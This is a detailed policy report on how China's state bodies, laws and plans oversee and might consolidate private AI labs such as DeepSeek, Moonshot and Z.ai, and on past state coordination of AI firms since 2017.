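# State coordination and possible consolidation of China's AI labs

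## China's AI labs, the state bodies above them, and what consolidation means

Most of China's leading artificial intelligence (AI) models come from private companies that compete for users, engineers and chips. The Communist Party-led state regulates these companies, invests in some of them and has powers to compel them that few other governments have. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* argues that Beijing has so much leverage over the companies that it has less need to seize them. It therefore judges the common assumption in Washington that Beijing could take them over overnight to be partly true but mostly misleading.

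Much of the disagreement comes from using the following terms loosely. Consolidation means bringing several labs' research, computing power or release decisions under one state-directed structure, with or without a change of ownership. Nationalization, in which the state takes ownership of a company, is one form of consolidation. State steering is milder, in that the state directs firms through rules, money, purchasing and guidance but leaves them separate and privately run.

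A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. Developers train such models with large amounts of compute, or processing power, which they measure in chips or arithmetic operations (FLOP). Training produces a very long list of numbers, called the model's parameters or weights. A company can keep the weights on its own servers and sell access to the model, or it can publish them. Anyone can download, run and modify a model with published weights, known as an open-weight model, and nobody can recall the copies. Several of China's leading labs publish their weights, so it matters a good deal who makes these irreversible release decisions.

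### The labs and their owners

The ownership of DeepSeek, a Hangzhou lab that publishes its models' weights, is unusually easy to trace. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, took no outside money until 2026. That June the company raised about 51 billion yuan, of which Liang personally invested some 20 billion, the largest share, according to Jiang and Chen's *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding secures Liang Wenfeng’s grip* (2026). The internet company Tencent invested about 10 billion and the battery maker CATL about 5 billion. A second round in the autumn raised 105.5 billion yuan (about $15.8 billion). State investors supplied 27% of that, up from 2% of the first round, according to 智东西's *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026), which took its figures from The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*. The state investors included the telephone companies China Mobile and China Telecom, the investment bank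 CICC and the insurer China Life.

That is a large move toward state funding but a small one toward state control. The second-round money went into a partnership that holds 17.3% of DeepSeek, according to company registration data reported in Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser*, so the state investors' part of the round amounts to a little under 5% of the company. *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？* (郑, 2026) reports that these investors have no votes. The national AI fund is a partial exception because it invested in the first round, outside the partnership that Liang manages, but its roughly 980 million yuan bought less than a third of 1% of DeepSeek.

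Moonshot, in Beijing, makes the Kimi models. Yang Zhilin founded it in 2023 after doing AI research at Carnegie Mellon University. Its investors include Alibaba, Tencent and the venture firms IDG Capital and HSG (formerly Sequoia Capital China), and in May 2026 China Mobile and the delivery company Meituan joined a funding round of over $2 billion, according to China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Firm Files for Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (2026). Moonshot released Kimi K3 with open weights in July 2026. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, and the company says it is the largest open-weight model in the world.

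Z.ai, until recently called Zhipu, grew out of Tsinghua University. Its shares have traded in Hong Kong since January 2026 (Yicai Global, *Z.AI Rises After Chinese Firm Narrows First-Half Loss*). In June it made its GLM-5.2 model open source. Chang (2026), in *Zhipu AI’s stock rockets after Chinese firm makes GLM-5.2 open source*, read the release as part of a commercial trend in which Chinese companies seek users driven away by rising American prices. MiniMax, in Shanghai, also trades in Hong Kong and has published the weights of its main language models.

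The other three labs are part of large internet companies. Alibaba, whose shares trade in New York and Hong Kong, has published many of its Qwen models but offers some of the strongest, such as Qwen3-Max, only as a paid service. Tencent, which trades in Hong Kong and whose largest shareholder is the Dutch-listed investor Prosus, has published some of its Hunyuan models. ByteDance, TikTok's parent company and the owner of the Doubao chatbot, is private and owned by its founders, staff and global investment funds. It keeps its best models closed but has published some smaller ones. Three big companies from other parts of the technology industry have also begun to build their own models, according to The Information's *China’s AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded*, which likened them to Epic Games, Apple and DoorDash.

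These owners overlap a good deal. Tencent runs its own model team and has invested in both DeepSeek and Moonshot. Alibaba backs Moonshot, which competes with Alibaba's own Qwen. China Mobile, which the central government owns, has also invested in both DeepSeek and Moonshot. The labs still compete with each other, so shared shareholders alone are not evidence of consolidation.

China also has AI institutes that are funded largely with public money: the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and Zhejiang Lab in Hangzhou. They do research, run computing facilities and publish their own models, but the companies developed the models that made Chinese AI famous.

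### Which state body does what

China has no single ministry for AI. Two Communist Party commissions set direction, and the bodies below them each control a different policy tool.

| Body | Where it sits | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Central Science and Technology Commission | Party | Sets national strategy for science and technology |
| Central National Security Commission | Party, with Xi Jinping as chair | Coordinates security policy across the Party, the military and the government |
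| Ministry of State Security (MSS) | Government | Runs civilian intelligence and counterintelligence |
| Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) | Party and government at once | Controls online content, registers algorithms, regulates public AI services |
| Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) | Government | Runs export controls |
| National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) | Government | Drafts the five-year plans and steers large investments, including computing hubs |
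| Ministry of Science and Technology | Government | Funds research and, since 2023, serves as the office of the Party's science commission |
| State-owned Assets Supervision and Administration Commission (SASAC) | Government | Holds the state's ownership of central firms such as China Mobile and China Telecom |

The most influential of these agencies has changed over time. Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, divide the years since 2017 into eras and name a leading agency for each. The science ministry led at first, when the aim was to spend and build, and the CAC had only a marginal role. The CAC took over from 2020, as the leadership grew confident in Chinese technology and worried that recommendation algorithms were weakening its control of information. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, the Party turned to the NDRC to tie AI to economic growth, and the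 CAC had to share influence over AI policy. They see a cycle in which the leadership loosens control when it feels behind and tightens it when it feels strong. Four eras in eight years are limited evidence for a cycle, and Singer and Sheehan say the pattern has become harder to read since DeepSeek's success, because technological confidence now favors tighter control while a weak economy favors looser control.

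The labs also have some influence over the rules they work under. In April 2023 the CAC published draft rules for generative AI that would have made developers guarantee the truth and accuracy of all their training data and outputs, which no developer could do. Chinese scholars published objections, and companies, especially Baidu, lobbied quietly. The final rules, published in July 2023, adopted many of the scholars' suggestions. The CAC made these concessions within three months because Beijing needed the firms to catch up.

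Provinces and cities have their own policies and money. Singer and Sheehan write that after the national AI plan of 2017, local governments wrote their own strategies, built research parks and offered subsidies to attract companies, each hoping to become a national hub. They could already invest through public venture funds. Chinese governments created an average of 238 of these a year between 2013 and 2018, many of them in inland regions that private investors avoided. In March 2025, funds belonging to Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu all invested in Zhipu, a Beijing company.

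Yu (2026), in *China's Approach to AI*, says the arrangement is best summed up by an official slogan: the government builds the stage and enterprises put on the show. The stage includes power stations, data centres in poor western provinces such as Guizhou and Gansu, a protected market for domestic chips, and universities with quotas for computer science. Yu calls the show "managed pluralism". The term fits the rivalry between localities as well as between companies, and it suggests a difficulty for any merger that is often overlooked when people talk about "Beijing". A city that has spent years courting a lab would lose something if the central government folded that lab into a national body elsewhere.

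### Five steps of control

A state can have more or less control over a lab. The Cairo Review describes four stages of escalating control for the United States, which are visibility, conditional permission, operational integration and, as a last resort, seizure. Adding a step for advice, which matters more in China, makes five.

1. The state sees what a lab does. The CAC's algorithm register is the plainest case. It began with recommendation software in 2022, and the CAC later adapted it to generative AI, so that officials know which company runs which system.
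2. The state advises. Yu describes informal guidance to state-linked cloud companies and data centres to move away from Nvidia's chips and toward Chinese ones.
3. The state's permission is necessary. Moonshot had to dismantle its overseas holding company and become an onshore Chinese one before it could apply to sell shares in Hong Kong, after regulators issued new rules, as The Information's *Moonshot AI Files Confidentially for Hong Kong IPO* reported. Reported limits on foreign travel by AI staff belong here too, as do the export controls on 23 AI technologies that MOFCOM proposed in October 2026 in its Announcement No. 48.
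4. The state directs staff and compute. An order that moved a lab's engineers onto a government project, or decided which of its training runs got chips, would be a clear instance.
5. The state merges or owns the labs. The model from another industry is the merger of 2015, in which the state combined its two big train makers, CNR and CSR, into a single company, CRRC.

These steps need not happen in order, and several can apply to a lab at once. Moonshot needed approval to list its shares, while Alibaba, Tencent and Meituan were free to fund it and one another's rivals. The biggest difference is between permission and direction. A regulator can stop a lab from doing something by withholding permission, but the lab still chooses what to work on. Officials take over that choice when they assign the engineers and chips.

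The state is building some of the tools it would need to direct the labs. According to The Cairo Review, the Fifteenth Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030, includes language on national monitoring and dispatch of compute, and SASAC is pressing central state firms to invest more in computing. If more of the labs' computing came from these firms, officials could favour one lab over another by deciding whose jobs ran first. For now, the plans only make this possible. Renting capacity from a state telephone company is an ordinary purchase as long as the lab can also rent it elsewhere.

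The Cairo Review essay predicts that Beijing will stay on the lower steps as long as it can, building "a strategic exoskeleton" around the labs instead of absorbing them. It argues that the labs depend on engineers who could leave, on open research networks and on quick product cycles, and that a takeover would put all of these at risk. This argument rests on an outside analyst's view of Beijing's interests, and it would fail if the leadership came to weigh security above performance. The essay allows that this could happen in a crisis, but even then it predicts that tighter licensing, compulsory government access and control over compute would come before any formal seizure.

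### Why ownership is a poor test

Ownership is the easiest measure of state influence over a lab to look up, but it is unreliable. The partnership that took in DeepSeek's second-round money has 31 new partners. The firm that manages it holds 0.0001% of its capital, 郑 reported, and Liang owns 99% of that firm, according to 刘 (2026) in *DeepSeek千亿融资落地？*. That firm controls the partnership's shares, and the partners who supplied nearly all the money have no say over them. At ByteDance, a state-backed company has held just 1% of one of the main Chinese subsidiaries since 2021, but the stake comes with one of three board seats. Percentages alone would suggest that the state has more influence over DeepSeek than over that subsidiary.

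Custody of the model and authority over its release matter more for an AI lab than share ownership does. Whoever holds the weights can copy them, run them or block access to them. Release authority is the power to decide whether people outside the lab get the model at all. A government can take either power without buying shares, for example by requiring a lab to store its weights in an approved data centre and to ask permission before publishing them. For a programmer in Brazil or Germany who builds on Chinese open-weight models, those requirements would matter far more than a state fund buying half of Z.ai's stock, if the fund left the release policy alone.

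The clearest recent example comes from the United States, where in 2026 the government directed a temporary restriction on access to Fable 5, a model that its developer, Anthropic, had judged ready for the public. Officials believed that someone had found a way around its safeguards. Anthropic thought the problem was limited, but the government still restricted access, and the company remained privately owned throughout. The Cairo Review concludes that the contest has shifted from ownership to authority. One episode under American law cannot settle how Beijing would act, but it shows that authority over a model's release can shift quickly to the state without a change in ownership, even where the state has weaker tools than Beijing for taking it.

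### Evidence of unequal quality

Some of this is known precisely and some hardly at all. Z.ai and MiniMax publish accounts because stock exchanges require them to. DeepSeek does not, and the company registers give the partnership's stake to three decimal places but not the price investors paid, so the 105.5 billion yuan and the state's 27% rest on press reports. Such reports can be wrong or disagree. Before DeepSeek's first funding round, a state chip fund was rumoured to be leading it, but Liang led it instead. Jiang and Chen's source then valued the company at about 400 billion yuan, while 刘 gives about 330 billion. Even less is known about the Party commissions and the MSS, because they work largely in secret and most accounts of their dealings with the labs come from anonymous sources. Laws and plans are public, but a statute that grants a power does not show how often officials use it.

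## What Chinese law and state plans allow the government to demand

Unless the state declares a mobilization, China's main security and technology laws do not expressly allow officials to merge private AI labs or reassign their engineers. Officials can, however, inspect a chatbot before its public release, demand data, ask for help with intelligence work and stop people from leaving the country. Most of these powers belong to the lower steps of control, where the state sees what a lab does or withholds permission. They range from paperwork required for every public chatbot to wartime rules that may never apply to a lab.

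### Filing a public AI service

The generative AI rules that the CAC softened in 2023 require a security assessment and an algorithm filing from any service able to shape public opinion or mobilize people (article 17). In practice, that covers any chatbot open to the Chinese public. Article 2 exempts organizations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China, so these rules do not require a licence to train a model. A new chatbot goes through roughly the following steps.

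1. The company tests its own model. TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, set the pass marks in a 2024 document that later became the basis of a national standard. Staff check at least 4,000 items of training data by hand, and 96% must be acceptable. They put at least 1,000 test questions to the model, and 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions, but no more than 5% of a set of legitimate ones.
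2. The company sends the results to the CAC's provincial office, together with its terms of service, its rules for labelling data, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions.
3. The provincial office reviews the documents, tries out the model and passes the case to the national CAC.
4. If the national CAC agrees, the service receives a filing number and can open to the public.
5. The company also enters its algorithm in the CAC's separate register, with a description and a self-assessment. The register's rules allow ten working days after launch for this.

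A company that merely builds an app on somebody else's filed model goes through a lighter local registration.

A company has to wait for the CAC's answer before it can launch, so it is in effect asking for permission, although the official term, "filing", suggests that it only notifies the state. The pass marks concern the content of the training data and the answers, and the standard's list of risks begins with breaches of "core socialist values", such as inciting people to overthrow the state. The pass marks do not measure whether a model could help someone break into a bank, so an official who wanted to hold back a model because it was too capable would need a different test.

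Officials can also inspect a service after launch. Under article 19, the company must then explain the source, scale and type of its training data, its labelling rules and how its algorithm works, and must give inspectors technical help. Filing is one of the few powers in this field with public figures on its use. The CAC reported that 302 services had completed filing by the end of 2024. It does not publish a list of refusals, so outsiders cannot tell how often it rejected a model or how long it made companies wait.

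### Data and secrets

The Data Security Law of 2021 classifies data by the harm that leaking, altering or misusing it would cause. The top class, "core" data, concerns national security, the lifelines of the economy, important aspects of people's livelihoods or major public interests (article 21). Ministries and regions define the next class, "important" data, in catalogues. A company that holds important data must name a person responsible for it, assess the risks regularly and report the results, and it generally needs to pass a CAC security assessment before sending the data abroad. The law calls for stricter management of core data, and violations of those rules that harm national security can lead to fines of up to 10 million yuan and possible closure.

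A lab may not know which class its data is in. Since 2024 the CAC has let companies assume, for transfers abroad, that their data is not important unless a regulator has notified them or published a list that includes it. This makes compliance easier but leaves the decision with the regulator. The law defines data as any record of information in electronic or other form, which is broad enough to include a model's weights. If a ministry listed the weights of frontier models as important data, a lab would arguably need a security assessment before publishing them, because anyone abroad could download them. This is an inference from the definitions, and the state has since chosen to use export control for much the same purpose.

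Article 35 is more direct. It requires organizations to cooperate when the police or state security organs need their data to protect national security or investigate crime, though the authorities must first go through strict approval procedures. The fine for refusing is between 50,000 and 500,000 yuan, which is trivial for Alibaba. But refusing could have more serious consequences than the fine, because regulators can also withhold things a company needs.

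The Chinese text of the State Secrets Law (2024) defines a state secret as a matter of national security or interests that officials have classified through a legal procedure and that only a limited group may know for a set time (article 2). A private lab's training method is therefore not a state secret merely because it is valuable. Under article 5, in LexisNexis' *Law of the People's Republic of China on Guarding State Secrets* (2024), companies and citizens must protect state secrets, as must state bodies. If a lab takes on classified work, staff with access to secrets need approval to travel abroad, and when they leave the job they enter a cooling-off period with limits on travel and new employment. The law lists science and technology among the subjects that can be secret, so classifying a project would let the state restrict where these staff travel and work without changing the company's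 ownership.

The 2024 revision also added "work secrets", which Carlsson (2025), in *Kinas underrättelselag*, describes as information below the level of a state secret that could cause harm if leaked. WilmerHale's *China Revised the State Secrets Law* (2024) warned that the category is unclear and could be read broadly, while Geopolitechs' *Will China's revised State Secrets Law add risks for foreign businesses?* argued that it mainly concerns government staff. If Geopolitechs is right, the category matters more for the public AI institutes than for DeepSeek.

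### Who may leave the country

Three Chinese laws let the government prevent citizens from travelling abroad even if they have not broken any law. Human Rights Watch notes that article 12(5) of the Exit and Entry Administration Law lets the authorities stop anyone who "may endanger national security or interests" from leaving, and that article 13 of the Passport Law lets them refuse a passport on similar grounds. Article 33 of the 2023 Counterespionage Law gives the state security authorities a similar power.

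State Council Order No. 841, which took effect on 15 September 2026, added a ground for exit bans that bears directly on AI engineers. Article 4 allows the commerce ministry and other departments to stop citizens from leaving if they violate rules on export control or the import and export of technology "in ways that may endanger national industrial security or technological security" (Sinocism, *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration*, 2026). The article sets a period of six months to three years for bans on people who obtained travel documents by fraud, crossed the border illegally or endangered national security through offences abroad, but it sets no limit for the technology ban. It also requires a prior penalty of administrative detention in cases of document fraud or illegal crossing, but no prior penalty for technology violations, so the department imposing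 the ban could apparently decide for itself that a violation took place.

Two early readings of the order differ on when it allows exit bans. Song and Guan (2026), in *In-Depth Analysis of State Council Order No. 841*, conclude that a ban requires both a violation and a possible danger, and that nobody may be stopped solely because of their occupation or employer. CISTEC, a Japanese centre for trade security, reads the article as a clear legal basis for bans wherever national security may be at risk, even if no particular export rule was broken, and connects it to the reported exit ban on the head of the AI company Manus. The order's wording fits Song and Guan's reading better. In practice the difference is small, because officials who cannot show a violation can still use the older article 12(5).

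Song and Guan's advice to companies shows that a violation could easily arise. They tell companies to ask whether remote access, cloud storage or even a conversation could count as moving controlled technology across the border, and they single out a move to an overseas competitor for review. Article 6 requires written notice of the reasons for a ban and how to challenge it, except where notice could affect national security or a criminal investigation, so an engineer in a sensitive case might learn of the ban only at the airport.

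According to Song and Guan, an employer's internal travel approval and custody of passports rest on different legal bases from an exit ban, and border officers enforce a ban only when a competent authority has imposed one. Human Rights Watch found that passport collection has spread from senior officials to lower-level public employees, including university staff. This matters for researchers at public institutes, but the order itself creates no general duty for a private company's engineers to get approval for travel.

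### The duty to help the intelligence agencies

The *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017) is the best-known and most disputed of these laws. Article 7 obliges every organization and citizen to support, assist and cooperate with intelligence work "in accordance with the law", and to keep secret what they learn about it. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies require that help. Article 16 lets officers with the right papers enter restricted places, question people, and examine or take relevant files and materials. Article 17 also lets them requisition vehicles, communications equipment and buildings, which the agency must return and pay for. Under article 28, anyone who obstructs the work faces up to 15 days' detention, or prosecution if the obstruction is a crime.

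Read broadly, these articles would let the MSS ask an AI lab for a user's conversations, the details of a software flaw that a model had found, or a copy of the model's weights. *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law* (Tanner 2017) called the law's obligations ill-defined and open-ended. Carlsson notes that a May 2017 draft listed companies among the bodies with a duty to help, while the final text says only "organizations". Carlsson takes this as a deliberate choice to leave no kind of organization out. When Huawei's lawyers pointed out that no law explicitly mentions building a backdoor into a product, Lester Ross, a Beijing partner at WilmerHale, told the Financial Times that this argument was "disingenuous". The newspaper itself noted that the laws never define cooperation.

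The narrow reading relies on other articles. Article 11 directs the agencies to gather information on conduct that endangers China's security and involves foreign organizations or people. Article 8 requires them to follow the law and respect rights, article 19 forbids them to exceed their powers or leak business secrets, and article 27 lets anyone report abuses. The penalty is for obstruction, and politely declining to help arguably doesn't amount to that. *China's intelligence law and the country's future intelligence competitions*, which the Canadian intelligence service published, likewise ties article 14 requests to agencies acting within their proper authority. On this reading, the MSS could demand the records of an employee it suspected of spying, but could not collect one lab's weights to give to a competitor.

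The legal texts don't fully support either side. Article 10 allows the agencies to use "necessary" means at home and abroad, which is hard to reconcile with a purely defensive purpose. The Strategist's *Huawei and the ambiguity of China's intelligence and counter-espionage laws* also quotes counterespionage rules under which refusing to help state security organs when the law requires it shows an intention to obstruct them. These rules make the difference between declining and obstructing look smaller, but they cover only counterespionage, not everything the agencies might want.

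On paper, the limits are more real than most foreign commentary acknowledges. They offer companies weak protection, because the law sends complaints to unnamed "relevant authorities" and provides no independent body that could stop a request while it is under dispute. Carlsson's argument seems the most persuasive: the law confirmed an existing practice, and companies struggle to refuse more because of power relations and custom than because of any clause. The National Security Law of 2015 supports this, since it already required citizens and organizations to give state security, police and military organs "necessary support and assistance", as summarized by China Justice Observer. Repealing article 7 would probably change little for a lab in Hangzhou.

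These articles do not show how often the MSS sends requests to labs. Under the secrecy duty in article 7, a company could not lawfully announce that it had received one, so the lack of public cases is weak evidence of whether requests are rare or frequent.

### Requisition and mobilization

The revised National Defense Mobilization Law, in force since 1 October 2026, comes closest to letting the government direct a lab's work. It sets out the separate duties of military and civilian authorities, according to China Daily's *China revises defense mobilization law to boost security, modernize capabilities* (2026). Once the leadership declares a mobilization, organizations must carry out the tasks it assigns them. If reserves fall short, governments at the county level and above may requisition civilian resources, as CPPR's *China National Defense Mobilization law* explains.

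Article 60 lists the industries that must provide defence services after a declaration. According to the data company Datenna (2026), the list includes telecommunications, network security and defence research, but not AI. Tencent or a lab with military contracts could fall under one of those headings. The state would be more likely to use requisition for the others. Datenna's summary of the requisition rules includes all civilian facilities and equipment. That description fits data centres well, model weights less well, and engineers' knowledge not at all, though the state could reach engineers through the duties it places on citizens and employers.

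Under the *Law of the People's Republic of China on National Defense* (2020), governments compensate owners for their "direct economic losses" from requisition. A lab that lost its chips for six months could presumably claim for the chips, but it would have a harder time claiming for an unfinished model or lost customers.

The threshold for all this is high, but it has changed. *Beijing Is Preparing a Legal Framework for Mobilizing Resources* (Foreign Intelligence Service of Ukraine, 2026) identifies wider grounds for mobilization as the revision's key change. The 2010 law already covered threats to China's unity and security, so the important addition is threats to its "development interests". A foreign chip embargo could arguably count as such a threat, but a formal declaration by the country's top leadership would take much more than that argument.

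Some duties apply without a declaration. The April 2026 draft of the law required organizations to complete their preparations in peacetime (article 9), and the final law kept that duty. The draft also provided for a data service system to support mobilization (article 7). Jamestown Foundation's *Draft Law Would Exploit Tech for National Mobilization* interprets the technology provisions as a way to make civilian infrastructure a dependable base for military operations. In peacetime, a lab might only have to tell officials how many chips it has and where they are, but officials would need that information to requisition computing power efficiently.

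### The Party organization inside the company

Article 18 of the Company Law requires companies to let a Communist Party organization form under the Party's constitution and to provide the conditions for its activities. The Party constitution sets the threshold for forming one at three full members. Any lab with a few hundred graduates of leading Chinese universities will easily have that many, so a Party branch at a private lab is almost no evidence of who runs it.

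The Party organization's job depends on who owns the company. Under article 33 of the Party constitution, the organization in a private firm carries out Party policy, guides and supervises the firm in obeying the law, leads the trade union and promotes the firm's healthy development. In a state-owned enterprise, it has a leading role and discusses and decides major matters, and article 170 of the Company Law also gives it that role in companies that the state owns or controls. If the state bought a controlling stake in a private lab, the lab's Party organization would gain a formal part in major business decisions that it did not have before.

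The statutes do not give a private firm's Party committee a vote on which model to train or when to publish it. The committee has more influence than this formal role suggests, because its secretary is often a senior manager and officials can use the committee to pass messages.

### The whole-nation system, AI Plus and the five-year plan

Unlike statutes, plans tell ministries and local governments what to fund and build, and they affect companies mainly through money, contracts and access. The doctrine behind them is the "new whole-nation system", under which the Party concentrates the resources of the state, companies and universities on chosen technologies. Xi Jinping applied the phrase to AI at a Politburo session in April 2025. Six weeks later the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology met to turn his instructions into tasks, according to *Beijing Accelerates State-Led AI Mobilization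 Under Xi's 'New National System'* (Johnson, 2025). The tasks included more computing power, industrial datasets, technical standards, tax incentives and faster use of large models in factories.

Johnson calls the result "unambiguous state integration" of private firms, which is a stronger claim than the listed measures support. Nearly all of them are things the state offers or builds, and Johnson describes the firms' obligations as conditions of privileged access to capital, contracts and state data. A lab that can raise money elsewhere can, at least formally, decline those conditions. The Party's October 2025 recommendations for the Fifteenth Five-Year Plan also treated AI somewhat separately. They called for the whole-nation system and "extraordinary measures" in chips, machine tools, scientific instruments, basic software, advanced materials and biomanufacturing, and covered AI in a different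 passage about supply and use.

The State Council's "AI Plus" policy, published in August 2025, focuses mainly on the use of AI. It sets adoption targets for intelligent devices and AI agents of more than 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. It calls for better coordination of computing power through a national network, and for a system to evaluate models' capabilities, with the stated purpose of helping models improve. It also supports open-source communities and encourages universities to give students credit for open-source work, so in 2025 the central government wanted developers to publish more models.

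The Fifteenth Five-Year Plan has one chapter on the supply of compute, algorithms and data and another on strengthening companies as the main actors in innovation. The second chapter is hard to reconcile with a plan to merge the companies. The language on national monitoring and dispatch of compute, which The Cairo Review noted, suggests more central control, but a dispatch system could equally serve as a marketplace that fills idle data centres.

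The plan has more legal weight than its predecessors because a 2026 law sets procedures for drafting, approving, carrying out and supervising national development plans. Li Hongzhong, vice-chairman of the legislature, presented the draft law there in March and said in the official explanation that planning helps the country concentrate its strength on major undertakings. The procedures apply to governments, so an official who failed to build a computing hub would be at greater risk under them than a lab that ignored the plan's aims for AI.

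### Protection for private firms and the claim about pooled patents

The Private Economy Promotion Law, in force since May 2025, gives private companies some protections. It provides for equal access to markets, requires officials to follow legal limits and procedures when they take property, and entitles owners to fair compensation. It supports capable private firms in leading major national research projects but does not require them to. The law also affirms the Party's leadership, which business owners are expected to uphold. Nothing in it exempts a lab from the duties to file, hand over data or assist the intelligence agencies. It would give a company a stronger argument against a county that seized its servers to raise money than against the MSS.

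Johnson reports a much heavier obligation under a 2025 plan for building China into an intellectual property power. Firms in major state projects "must contribute proprietary IP to national pools" and accept centralized arbitration, Johnson writes. If that were right, any lab that joined a state project would be sharing its methods with its competitors, which would achieve much of what consolidation would.

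The claim looks overstated. The plan is an annual list of tasks for government departments. Such a document cannot by itself oblige a company to surrender its patents, and Johnson cites no clause that creates this duty. Chinese ministries do encourage patent pools, in which companies license patents jointly, but this encouragement does not oblige companies to take part.

The Science and Technology Progress Law, as revised in 2021, sets a firmer rule. Under article 32, a company that carries out a publicly funded research project normally owns the resulting intellectual property. But the state may use it free of charge, or license others to use it, when national security, national interests or major public interests require. The company also needs official approval before it transfers such property abroad or licenses it exclusively to someone there. These terms cover only the results of the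 funded project, so they do not apply to methods a lab develops in training runs it pays for itself, but they may apply to methods it develops while training a model on a state grant.

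## State coordination of AI firms since 2017: named champions, public institutes and computing networks

Since 2017 the Chinese state has tried to coordinate AI companies mainly by naming corporate champions, funding research institutes, planning a national computing network and pressing companies to use Chinese chips. None of these efforts merged rival labs, but each gives some idea of how companies respond when the state asks them to work toward a common goal. Nobody knows how Chinese AI would have developed without these efforts, so their histories are better evidence of what officials wanted and what happened next than of what the state caused.

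### The AI national team

In November 2017 the science ministry chose Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and the speech-recognition company iFlytek as its first national champions in AI, as Meng and Dai reported in the South China Morning Post. Each was to lead one field and open its tools to smaller companies. The ministry added SenseTime in 2018 and ten more companies in August 2019, according to Zhao's *China Adds Huawei, Hikvision to National AI Innovation Platform* (2019). The fifteen became China's "AI national team". DigiChina's *Drafting China's National AI Team for Governance* (2019) lists the fields of the first five companies, and EqualOcean's *10 Companies Join China's National Open Platform for Next Generation AI* lists the fields of the other ten.

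| Year | Companies and their fields |
|---|---|
| 2017 | Baidu (self-driving cars), Alibaba (smart cities), Tencent (medical imaging), iFlytek (speech and language) |
| 2018 | SenseTime (computer vision) |
| 2019 | Huawei (basic software and hardware), Yitu (visual computing), Megvii (image sensing), Hikvision (video sensing), MiningLamp (marketing), Ping An (inclusive finance), JD.com (supply chains), Qihoo 360 (cybersecurity), TAL (education), Xiaomi (smart homes) |

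The Ministry of Science and Technology's *Guidance on National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Open Innovation Platform Construction Work* (2019) sets out the terms for China's champions. Each had to build an "open innovation platform" in its field, offering other companies standard test data, ready-made models and software through open interfaces, and helping small firms develop and test products. The champions were to supply most of the money and report to the ministry every year. The ministry could close a platform if the company could no longer run it or if the platform harmed society.

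In return, the companies got access to things only the state could offer. DigiChina's examples include space for Baidu to test its cars, public medical data for Tencent, access to the court system for iFlytek, and access to surveillance systems for SenseTime. The state's steering was fairly light. The companies kept their staff, owners and main products, and many went on competing in one another's fields.

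The champions have a mixed record in language models, which came to dominate the industry after 2022. Of today's seven leading corporate labs, only Alibaba's and Tencent's belong to companies on the list, and the ministry had picked those two for smart cities and medical imaging. It did not pick ByteDance, which was already a large AI company in 2017. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax were founded later. Baidu released an early competitor to ChatGPT, Ernie Bot, in March 2023 but has since lost ground to newer rivals.

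The ministry seems to have rewarded companies for what they were already good at. Its rules called for one platform in each sub-field, with clear differences between them, yet four of the fifteen dealt with some form of computer vision, which was then the great commercial success of Chinese AI. It is a little unfair to judge the champions by their language models, since only iFlytek's field was close to language modelling. Huawei, whose field was basic hardware and software, has become more important to Chinese AI than one would guess from its own language models. American sanctions also distort the comparison, because by mid-2020 the United States had put seven of the fifteen on its export blacklist, several of them over surveillance in Xinjiang.

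The successes are just as hard to credit to the ministry. DigiChina judged that the companies would probably have built their platforms even without central planning, because leading AI firms in other countries were doing the same.

The state kept its champions when language models arrived. In July 2023 it chose six companies to help write national standards for the models, according to *China's AI development model in an era of technological deglobalization*, a paper from MERICS, a Berlin research institute that studies China. Five came from the national team, the sixth was the state-owned China Mobile, and none was a startup. Official recognition gave the older companies a say in the rules, but newer ones still overtook them. Yan Junjie left SenseTime, a member of the national team, to found one of these newer companies, MiniMax.

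### The public institutes

The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence opened in 2018 with support from the science ministry and the city government. Its Wu Dao project brought together researchers from several universities and was China's most ambitious early attempt at a large language model. In June 2021 the academy announced Wu Dao 2.0, which had 1.75 trillion parameters, ten times as many as OpenAI's GPT-3. This comparison favored Wu Dao, because it divided its parameters among many smaller networks and used only some of them for each piece of text, while GPT-3 used all of its parameters every time. Wu Dao never became a popular product, and China had nothing comparable to ChatGPT on the market when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022.

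The project was more important for the researchers it involved. Tang Jie, the Tsinghua professor who led Wu Dao, had helped found Zhipu (now Z.ai) in 2019. Yang Zhilin, who later founded Moonshot, had studied under Tang. In 2021, Tang and Yang, with Du, Qian and three other colleagues, introduced the GLM language model. Most of the seven worked at both the academy and Tsinghua. Z.ai still calls its models GLM. Two of China's leading labs therefore have roots in the same publicly funded circle, while DeepSeek grew out of Liang Wenfeng's hedge fund.

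Peng Cheng Laboratory, which the Guangdong and Shenzhen governments set up in 2018, has focused on computing. According to MERICS, its machines helped Huawei develop the PanGu language models on Huawei's Ascend 910 chips. The laboratory later built its own model, PengCheng Mind, with Huawei's MindSpore software. So Huawei chips could train a large language model years before DeepSeek had trouble with them, at least at a laboratory that had built its work around Huawei's equipment.

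The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, a public institute, has published the InternLM family of open-weight models and a widely used set of tests for comparing models. It also led the 2023 standards group, which included some of the country's largest technology companies, but it led them only in writing standards.

Zhu Songchun founded the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence in 2020 after many years at the University of California, Los Angeles. He doubts that ever larger language models will lead to general intelligence, and the institute instead aims to build machines that learn from little data and act on their own values. In 2024 it presented Tong Tong, a virtual child that sets itself tasks in a simulated home. A company with impatient investors would struggle to pursue such long-term, uncertain research, but so far the research has had little visible effect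 on the leading commercial models.

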